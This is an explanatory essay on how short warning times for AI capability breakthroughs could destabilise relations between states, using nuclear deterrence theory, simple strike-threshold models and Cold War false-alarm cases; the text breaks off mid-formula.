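# How short warning times for dangerous AI capabilities affect strategic stability

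## What do "warning time" and "strategic stability" mean?

Strategic stability exists when no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new weapons. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when missiles were about to cut a nuclear warhead's journey between continents to half an hour. Warning time, in its simplest sense, is the interval between the first sign of a danger and the point when it is too late to respond. Writers on international security now apply both ideas to artificial intelligence, because they worry that one state may come close to building an AI system powerful enough to upset the military balance, and that its rivals will learn of it late or from ambiguous evidence. The rivals would then have to choose between acting on a doubtful sign and risking waiting too long.

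As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the work of AI coding agents as arguably the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. The leading laboratories also hold stronger models than they release, so a foreign government cannot judge a rival's progress from the products on sale. The US and Chinese governments now discuss AI risk with each other, while the older arrangements for managing nuclear danger are weak. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that a return to such treaties is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers"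 in unresolved disputes. In place of a treaty, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Strategic stability and its two parts

Governments have used the phrase "strategic stability" for decades but have seldom defined it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of racing to build advanced AI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify only one formal agreement on it, the joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued on 1 June 1990. The two governments wanted the talks that would follow START, their first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, to make each side's weapons better able to survive an attack, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, and settle an appropriate relationship between offensive weapons and defences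 against them (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

Most of this reasoning depends on whether nuclear forces would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. When both sides have one, neither gains much by striking first, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will. This is also why the two governments wanted fewer warheads on each missile. An attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy a missile in a fixed silo that carries ten, which gives the attacker a reason to strike first and the owner a reason to fire the missile early.

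The two governments also made two smaller promises. At the start of each year, they would tell each other how they planned to change the size of their forces. They would also look for ways to lower the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough", the last of which bears on AI.

Analysts usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* takes this division from Edward Warner, an American representative at the New START talks. According to the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), the two concepts stay close to the 1990 statement, though crisis stability fits it better. In that statement, Washington and Moscow explicitly named first-strike incentives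 but addressed arms racing only indirectly, through reductions and the yearly exchange of plans.

The idea of crisis stability goes back to a 1958 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, as Pollack (2017) recounts. Schelling described two sides that both prefer peace, but each fears that the other is about to attack to avoid being struck first. As each side tries to guess what the other will do, a small temptation to strike first can grow until it causes a war that neither wanted.

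Acton thinks that crisis instability and arms-race instability, which are usually treated separately, are the same phenomenon at different speeds. In both, a state fears that its forces would not survive an enemy's first strike. Within minutes or days, such a state can fire first. Within hours or days, it can put its forces on higher alert, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months, it can move weapons it already has. Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis, and this seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba. Over years, a state can build more weapons.

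Critics have long objected that wars come from politics, and that nobody starts one because of how well a missile silo is protected. Acton agrees, but he still uses "strategic stability" for a narrower class of danger, in which relations are already bad and the fear of striking second makes them worse. Warner's two broader meanings, the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states and a generally harmonious world, cover too much to be useful here.

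*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on how AI hardware could help states give one another assurances, describes a feedback process in which an early lead in AI may make it easier to extend that lead. A state that believes this has a motive to stop a rival before the process starts, and to take risks in starting its own.

### Attack warning and capability warning

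"Warning" can mean either attack warning or capability warning. Attack warning is notice that an attack has begun or is about to begin, as when a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch. It is usually measured in minutes or days. Capability warning is notice that a rival is acquiring a dangerous capability, as when an intelligence report reveals a hidden enrichment plant where a state could make bomb material. It is usually measured in weeks to years.

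Intelligence officers use a related pair of terms that do not correspond exactly to these. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) surveys American usage since the Cold War. "Tactical" warning meant notice that the enemy had begun hostilities, at any time between launch and impact. "Strategic" warning meant notice before the attack, ideally during the preparations, and more recent writers give it a span such as six months to two years. Strategic warning can therefore cover both an army massing at a border and a weapons programme years from completion.

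The best-known nuclear literature is about attack warning, and some current work on AI continues it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers algorithms that would detect missile launches and points out that engineers would have to train them on simulated data, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. In both cases AI is part of the equipment leaders use to detect and assess an attack.

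In most scenarios about a race for advanced AI, rivals need warning of the AI itself. They usually fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice. The feared route is automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human help, and each better system does better research that yields a better system still. Rendall and colleagues add that this loop could include chip design and production as well as software. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything.

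A foreign superintelligence would matter to strategic stability chiefly because it might undermine second-strike forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability were very fast and undermined rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues list ways this could happen, such as finding submarines and mobile launchers or building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. He may well be right, but a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to act even if it is mistaken.

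### Effective warning time

How much use a warning is depends on what a government has to do before it can act on it. Effective warning time puts this as a subtraction:

effective warning time = time from the first sign until it is too late to act − (time to detect + time to check + time to decide + time to act)

If the answer is positive, a government has spare time to check the warning again. If it is zero, the response must go exactly to plan. If it is negative, the warning comes too late to help, however accurate it is.

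The standard case is a Russian missile flying to the United States, which takes around 30 minutes according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, what would happen in Washington during that time if the president wanted to launch U.S. land-based missiles before the warheads reached them. Blair, a former missile launch officer and a critic of quick launch, starts the clock when the Russian missile leaves the ground.

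| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: a satellite picks up the missile's hot exhaust | 0–1 | 1 |
| Check: warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real | 1–4 | 3 |
| Reach the president, connect advisers, brief on the options | 4–10 | 6 |
| Decide: the president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| Act: the order goes out, crews authenticate it, the missiles leave their silos | 17–27 | 10 |
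| Total | | 27 |

The president's thinking takes seven minutes, and everything else takes 20. Warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30, so the effective warning time is between zero and three minutes. Other estimates of the president's decision time differ slightly but are of the same order. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten minutes. Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows only two minutes for launching the land-based missiles and cites an upper figure of twelve minutes for the decision.

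The order of events is as much a problem as the total time. Ground radars, which can check the satellite's report by a different method, detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. Blair adds that some senior advisers fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events.

A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, about 15 minutes. At Blair's pace, even if the president took no time to decide, the last land-based missile would launch five minutes after the submarine's missile arrived.

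In the table, "too late" means too late to save the missiles in their silos. American submarines would begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads had landed, and the bombers would strike hours later. A second-strike capability therefore gives a president longer to decide whether to retaliate. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, finds that the pressure to fire silo missiles quickly depends on how badly the country needs them. The pressure would be slight if an attacker aimed at only a few of them, but it could return if a president feared losing the means of sending orders or expected to die in the attack.

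Warning time for AI capabilities can be calculated by the same subtraction, but the numbers are much less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival is twelve months from an AI system that would give it an irreversible lead. Intelligence services take five months to notice and three more to check, and the government needs one month to decide and two to act. That leaves one month to spare. If automated AI research halves the rival's twelve months while the other steps take as long as before, the response comes five months too late. A warning that arrives months ahead can therefore be less useful than one that arrives half an hour ahead, if the response to the first takes longer than the time left.

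The twelve months are also the least certain figure in the sum. Physics fixes a missile's flight time, but nobody can determine exactly when a research programme becomes dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that present measures of its capabilities are often inaccurate. In theory, a reliable figure would ease tensions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable people at most mental work). In that model, if dependable monitoring shows that a rival is far behind, the leader no longer faces immediate pressure to hurry and can put safety first.

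### False alarms, missed warnings and two kinds of strike

A false alarm is a warning of an attack or capability that does not exist. A missed warning is a real attack or capability that a state fails to recognise in time. Chambers and colleagues describe two corresponding mistakes a president could make, which are launching because of wrong information and failing to launch in time when doing so would have helped. As an example of a missed warning, Blair says that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

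Spending more time checking a report lowers the risk of acting on a false alarm but raises the risk of acting too late. Warning sooner does not always help, because, as Proctor notes, officials who hear warnings too early stop believing them. He also cites John Bird, once the senior American intelligence officer for warning, who said that a warning that comes too late is not a warning.

A state that believes a warning may decide to strike. The strike is preemptive if the state believes the other side is about to attack, and preventive if it wants to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Attack warning can therefore lead to a preemptive strike, and capability warning to a preventive one. Writers on AI often blur these terms. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for an attack on data centres and chip factories before a superintelligence exists, which is preventive by these definitions.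 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses "preemption" to mean deploying one's own system before the rival does, with no attack involved.

A state can have reason to launch a preventive strike if it expects a rival to be able to attack later and doubts the rival's promises, even if it doesn't believe the rival is about to attack or wants to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore examines how a leading state could convince others that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against them. This reassurance would only have to last until the strategic situation changed.

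## Why does short warning make striking first more tempting?

A government can put off deciding how to respond to a doubtful warning if it expects a clearer one later. Otherwise it has to decide on the evidence it has, and if it has enough to lose, it may strike on a suspicion that it thinks is probably wrong.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes the general argument that states that a surprise attack cannot destroy "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". It compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear and still stop it. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by the time one of them showed its intentions. Metternich, who ran Austrian foreign policy, therefore claimed a right to interfere in the internal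 affairs of smaller states. Jervis attributes this kind of behaviour to the "security dilemma", in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

### The strike threshold

A small model shows how much the prospect of later warning matters. A government sees a sign that a rival is about to attack, or is about to gain a capability the government fears. It can strike now or wait. Four quantities decide which looks better:

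- p is the probability that the threat is real.
- C is the cost of striking now, including retaliation and diplomatic damage.
- L is the loss if the threat is real and nobody stops it.
- w is the probability that a government that waits will still recognise a real threat in time to stop it, at the same cost C.

Striking costs C whether or not the threat is real. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is false. If it is real, waiting costs C with probability w and L with probability 1 − w, so the expected cost of waiting is p[wC + (1 − w)L]. Striking becomes the cheaper choice when p rises above this value:

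strike threshold = C / [wC + (1 − w)L]

The figures below are invented. They set C at 30 and L at 100.

| Chance of recognising a real threat later (w) | Expected cost of waiting if the threat is real | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.00 |

If a government has no hope of later warning, it strikes once it thinks the threat is just over 30 per cent likely. If its estimates are accurate, nearly seven in ten strikes made at that level of suspicion would hit a rival that posed no danger. A government that is 90 per cent sure of a second chance waits until it thinks the threat is 81 per cent likely.

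In the model, w is the chance that a government will still have time to act after waiting, and it depends on effective warning time. In the invented case of a rival twelve months from a decisive AI system, halving that time to six months turned a month to spare into a five-month shortfall. That would lower w from close to 1 to close to 0.

The threshold also depends on the cost of a strike, C, and on the size of the loss. With w at 0.5, cutting C from 30 to 15 lowers the threshold from 0.46 to 0.26. Cutting the loss from 100 to 60, with C back at 30, raises the threshold from 0.46 to 0.67.

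The model assumes that a strike always works. If it works only half the time, L counts for half as much in the formula, and the threshold at w = 0 doubles to 0.60. The model also assumes that a late strike is no harder than an early one. If delay does make a strike harder, waiting looks worse and the threshold falls.

### What sets the costs

In the late 1950s, American strategists worked out what drives C and L for nuclear forces. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) attacked the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would have to survive the missiles first. He estimated that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything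 outside the bomb crater, each would have around a one in a million chance of surviving.

He then imagined two countries that could each destroy the other's forces by striking first, and compared them to gunmen in a Western duel, where each runs an extraordinary risk by letting the other shoot first. In the model, this makes C very small and L very large for both countries. If C is 5, L is 100 and there is no hope of later warning, a suspected one-in-twenty chance of attack is enough to justify a strike.

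Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, turned Wohlstetter's reasoning into a formula. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting:

critical risk = (peace − striking first) / [(peace − striking first) + (both striking − being struck while waiting)]

Each term is the value Soviet leaders place on that outcome. The strike threshold above is a special case of this formula, with w added to show the effect of later warning.

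Ellsberg wanted each side's critical risk to be high, so that the ambiguous radar signals any warning system occasionally produces would not make an attack look sensible. He mainly recommended making American forces harder to destroy without making them much better at striking first, for example by moving weapons to submarines. In the model, this raises the Soviet C. It also lowers the American L, because the United States would lose less by being struck first.

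His example of a bad choice was a plan to base medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the damage the Soviets would suffer after striking first. But the missiles would do great damage if the Americans fired first, which raises the Soviet L and lowers the Soviet threshold. They would also make an American first strike more attractive, and Soviet leaders would know it. Wohlstetter had raised a similar objection to the Thor and Jupiter missiles Washington was sending to its allies. He feared that the missiles could not survive to retaliate and would look like preparations for a surprise attack.

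### How one side's fear raises the other's

So far p has been a fixed number, but it is partly an estimate of what a frightened rival will do. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war. The paper, which is also a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so out of fear of the other.

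Schelling's first model of surprise attack produced no gradual spiral toward war, which went against his own intuition. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and simultaneous attack 0. Each player also had some chance of attacking for no good reason, and both players knew those chances. If each chance is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If either chance goes above 0.5, both attack at once. Reasoning about what "he thinks that I think" does not change the outcome, because the original chances alone determine whether an attack is justified.

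In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) studied games that stay completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on that advantage, which is only one of several factors that together decide whether a crisis is stable.

Schelling found that when players have imperfect warning systems, their fears of attack can feed each other in a spiral. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, a rule that reduces one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will therefore accept weaker evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm. Its rival sees that the chance of being attacked has risen and accepts weaker evidence too.

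As an invented example, suppose each side sees a 20 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Each then loosens its rule for when to attack, which raises its chance of attacking by mistake. The increase is half the chance it sees of being attacked if it reacts moderately, and seven-tenths if it reacts strongly.

| Round | Estimated chance of attack, moderate reaction | Estimated chance of attack, strong reaction |
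|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Eventual level | 0.40 | 0.67 |

With a moderate reaction, fear doubles and then levels off at 0.40. Two governments with an even chance of later warning would get through this crisis, because fear stays below their threshold of 0.46. Two governments with no later warning would pass their threshold of 0.30 in the second round. With a strong reaction, even the first pair would pass its threshold in the third round. Short warning probably does harm in both ways, by lowering the threshold and by giving each side a reason to fire on weaker evidence.

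Both sides would be safer if they agreed to loosen their rules less, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other was complying. An inspector can count radars but cannot see how much evidence a government will demand in an emergency. Schelling suggested instead that a state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In the model, improving a rival's warning system raises the rival's w and therefore its threshold, which lowers one's own p.

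### Why promises may not help

Promises not to attack can fail even when two sides that fear each other understand each other perfectly. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to a war, but one or both would have a reason to break the bargain later, and no higher authority could enforce it.

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters do not lead them to cooperate, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed. Fearon showed that no peaceful bargain between states can hold if the advantage of attacking first, measured as a difference in the chance of winning, is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state wins 70 per cent of the time when it attacks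 and 40 per cent when it defends, the advantage is 0.3. War costs of 0.1 each, as a share of what is in dispute, are then too low for a peaceful bargain to hold, while costs of 0.2 each are high enough.

A state can have a preventive motive to attack even without a first-strike advantage. This can happen when it knows its rival is growing stronger. The rising state may sincerely want peace now, but it cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In the strike-threshold model, L therefore includes everything a weaker state would have to concede, as well as the damage from a war.

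In Fearon's model, a declining state does better by attacking preventively when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much states care about the next period compared with this one. If δ = 0.9 and c = 4, war costs the declining state two-fifths of the total value in dispute. The declining state still does better by attacking if the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.30 to 0.60, but not if the chance will go only from 0.30 to 0.35. A sudden large shift is therefore much more dangerous than a small one. Fearon also notes that the rising state can have a reason to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack.

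Powell (2006) later argued that preventive war and preemptive attacks have the same basic mechanism. This supports using one threshold for both, although the numbers in it would be very different for each.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds a superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war (preventive war, as the term is used here). Fearon's argument extends naturally to this case because a superintelligence would be an extreme example of a sudden shift in power. Whether the risk is significant depends on how sudden the shift would be and whether a rival would anticipate it.

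### How often states have struck first

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that fear of being struck first is not a strong cause of war. In a 1995 article subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen", the political scientist Dan Reiter counted three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. That would be about 4 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 in the databases Lindley (2006) used for a separate study.

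Even the most famous of the three cases, 1914, is disputed. Jervis held that both sides believed whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable advantage, so both felt strong pressure to preempt. Machine guns and trenches soon proved that belief wrong. Fearon replies that Europe's leaders had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He adds that striking first became a concern only late in the crisis, and that its political disadvantages weighed against it to the end. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

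The wider theory, that war is more likely when attack is easier than defence, has a mixed record too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) calls the European evidence "decidedly mixed". In the theory's favour, the major powers have been at peace with one another since nuclear weapons appeared, and states that share a border have fought far more often than states that don't. The political scientist Van Evera defends the theory but thinks the more urgent problem is controlling the illusion that attack has the advantage. In the model, a false belief about C or L lowers the threshold just as much as a true one.

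Reiter's finding is good evidence that leaders do not strike at every alarm. It fits the model if C is usually high, and the political damage from firing first is one reason to think it is. With C at 60, L at 100 and an even chance of later warning, a government would have to be 75 per cent sure of the threat before striking. But a high threshold can also be dangerous. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defence to dominate and kept a relaxed military posture. Jervis points out that this suited a Germany content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany was not.

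The finding is less reassuring about capability warning, because fear of a rival's future strength has probably started more wars than fear of an imminent attack. Fearon judges this preventive motive to be the more common one, and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is sweeping, and Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the war of 1914. States have also bombed rivals' nuclear facilities for preventive reasons without a general war following.

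Most of the wars in these counts also began before any state could destroy another's forces in half an hour, and there are too few nuclear cases to make up for this. No state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose there have been twenty crises in which one might have done so. If the risk were close to zero, we would expect all twenty to pass without a nuclear strike, but a risk as high as 14 per cent per crisis would still produce the same record one time in twenty.

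That calculation ignores differences between the crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts them by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. Peaceful outcomes in crises where neither side feared a disarming strike are weak evidence about how a crisis would end if both sides feared one.

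## How did false alarms of nuclear attack arise, and how close did they come to war?

No government has fired a nuclear missile because of a false alarm. But between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, almost two a week, to decide whether something their sensors had detected threatened North America. The count comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an inquiry by two senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

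NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, processed the warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup post and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If a signal looked like a missile, duty officers at NORAD and the other three posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander then thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and took the first steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

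Satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. Ground radars could check the satellites' warnings because they track solid objects rather than heat.

Sometimes only one radar detected a supposed attack, and officers had little time to wait for a second to confirm it. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call about it at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. The rules required the Pentagon duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but he held back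 because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom thought the president, if connected, would have had only uncertain data and no basis for a confident decision.

### Test data and a faulty chip

Five weeks later, on 9 November 1979, the false data came from inside NORAD. Staff were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data fed into the live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate $16 million test facility.

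Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars, which also sent them data directly, showed no attack. In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the conference had judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes.

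Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. He had reason to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's findings, so his account is probably more reliable.

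Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets could hardly be blamed for worrying. In a memo described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that official complacency about them disturbed him.

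At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, although NORAD's commander had by then confirmed there was no threat.

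A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To keep its lines open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Officers at all the posts disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

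On 6 June 1980, engineers looking for the fault ran the system in the same configuration and reproduced the fault. Strategic Air Command (SAC) crews started their engines again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists the incident as a threat assessment conference. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, says officers contained it at a lower level.

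The best-known story of these years probably dates from 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June. The hour fits the June alarm, and 2,200 is the kind of number a chip that turned zeros into twos would produce.

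### The Soviet satellite and the Norwegian rocket

The public evidence on the two Russian cases is much thinner. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve more than five missiles. Ground radars then detected no missiles.

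During the 1983 false alarm, Petrov's job was to judge the satellite data and report upwards, and people far above him would have had to decide on a launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role by giving the popular version, in which only his doubts stopped a Soviet launch. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) treats the event as roughly equal to a threat assessment conference that went no further.

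His report mattered because the people above him were frightened. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983 he led the Soviet Union.

On 25 January 1995, a research rocket set off a false alarm that reached Russian President Boris Yeltsin. Scientists had launched it from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and to them the rocket looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Yeltsin opened the briefcase that links the Russian president to the nuclear command system and conferred with his military chiefs. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other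 alarm that led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider immediate nuclear retaliation.

The Norwegian rocket was real and the radars tracked it correctly. The alarm arose because Russia mishandled the notice, so better sensors would not have prevented it. Each of the four alarms had a different cause, which supports Brown's warning to Carter in July 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alert.

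### Estimates of the risk

The NORAD alarms prompted several attempts to calculate the risk of war by mistake. *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, modelled the steps from detection to decision and compared two launch policies. Under "launch under attack", a president fires only after both satellites and radars have reported an attack. Under "launch on warning", as these studies narrowly define it, a report from one kind of sensor is enough. Marsh found that accidental war was not very probable under the stricter policy but significantly more likely under the looser one.

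The looser policy is tempting because it gives leaders more time. The study's supplement, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), draws on earlier work for the following best guesses of how many minutes a leader would have to decide.

| Apparent attack | Both kinds of sensor required | One kind is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles aimed at the United States | 15 | 20 |
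| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | 0 | 3 |
| Land-based missiles aimed at Russia | 11 | 16 |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Russia | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the second kind of sensor takes about five minutes, which is too long in a submarine attack. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reasoned in *Accidental Nuclear War* that both superpowers would therefore feel forced to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. They combined a model of the warning sequence with NORAD's figures on false alarms, and concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

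The figure assumes both sides have adopted launch on warning, and it leaves out the chance that a leader would hesitate, so it does not mean that a long crisis has an even chance of ending in nuclear war. It also does not measure how often such crises happen.

Barrett and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For a mistaken launch, a false alarm must occur, officers must fail to dismiss it, and a leader must decide to fire. The researchers treat false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms occur independently and at a constant average rate. They add together the rates of different kinds of alarm, then multiply by the probability of each further condition. For example, with invented figures, if there are two serious alarms a year, one in a hundred convinces the officers, and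 a leader would fire half the time, the rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 mistaken launches a year, or one per hundred years.

One study used NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983 and the history of crises to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons by mistake. Its average estimate was 2 per cent per year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. The average fell to 1 per cent if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. Crises therefore account for about half of the estimated risk, although the study's inputs imply that they take up only about half a day in an average year.

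The weakest input to the study's estimates is the chance that a leader would fire on a convincing false alarm. No such case had occurred in a crisis, so the study treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages 50 per cent. For calm periods, the only case was Yeltsin's decision not to fire, which gave an average of 33 per cent. If a leader would fire only one time in a hundred, the estimates are at least 30 times too high. Decades of peace don't prove that the risk is small, because even at 2 per cent a year there would be a 47 per cent chance of no mistaken launch in the 37 years the study covers.

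### The chance of an unresolved alarm

Time to decide enters the Barrett study through a simple formula. It assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm is exponentially distributed, so that most alarms clear quickly and a few drag on. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the time runs out is then:

chance unresolved = e^(−T/m)

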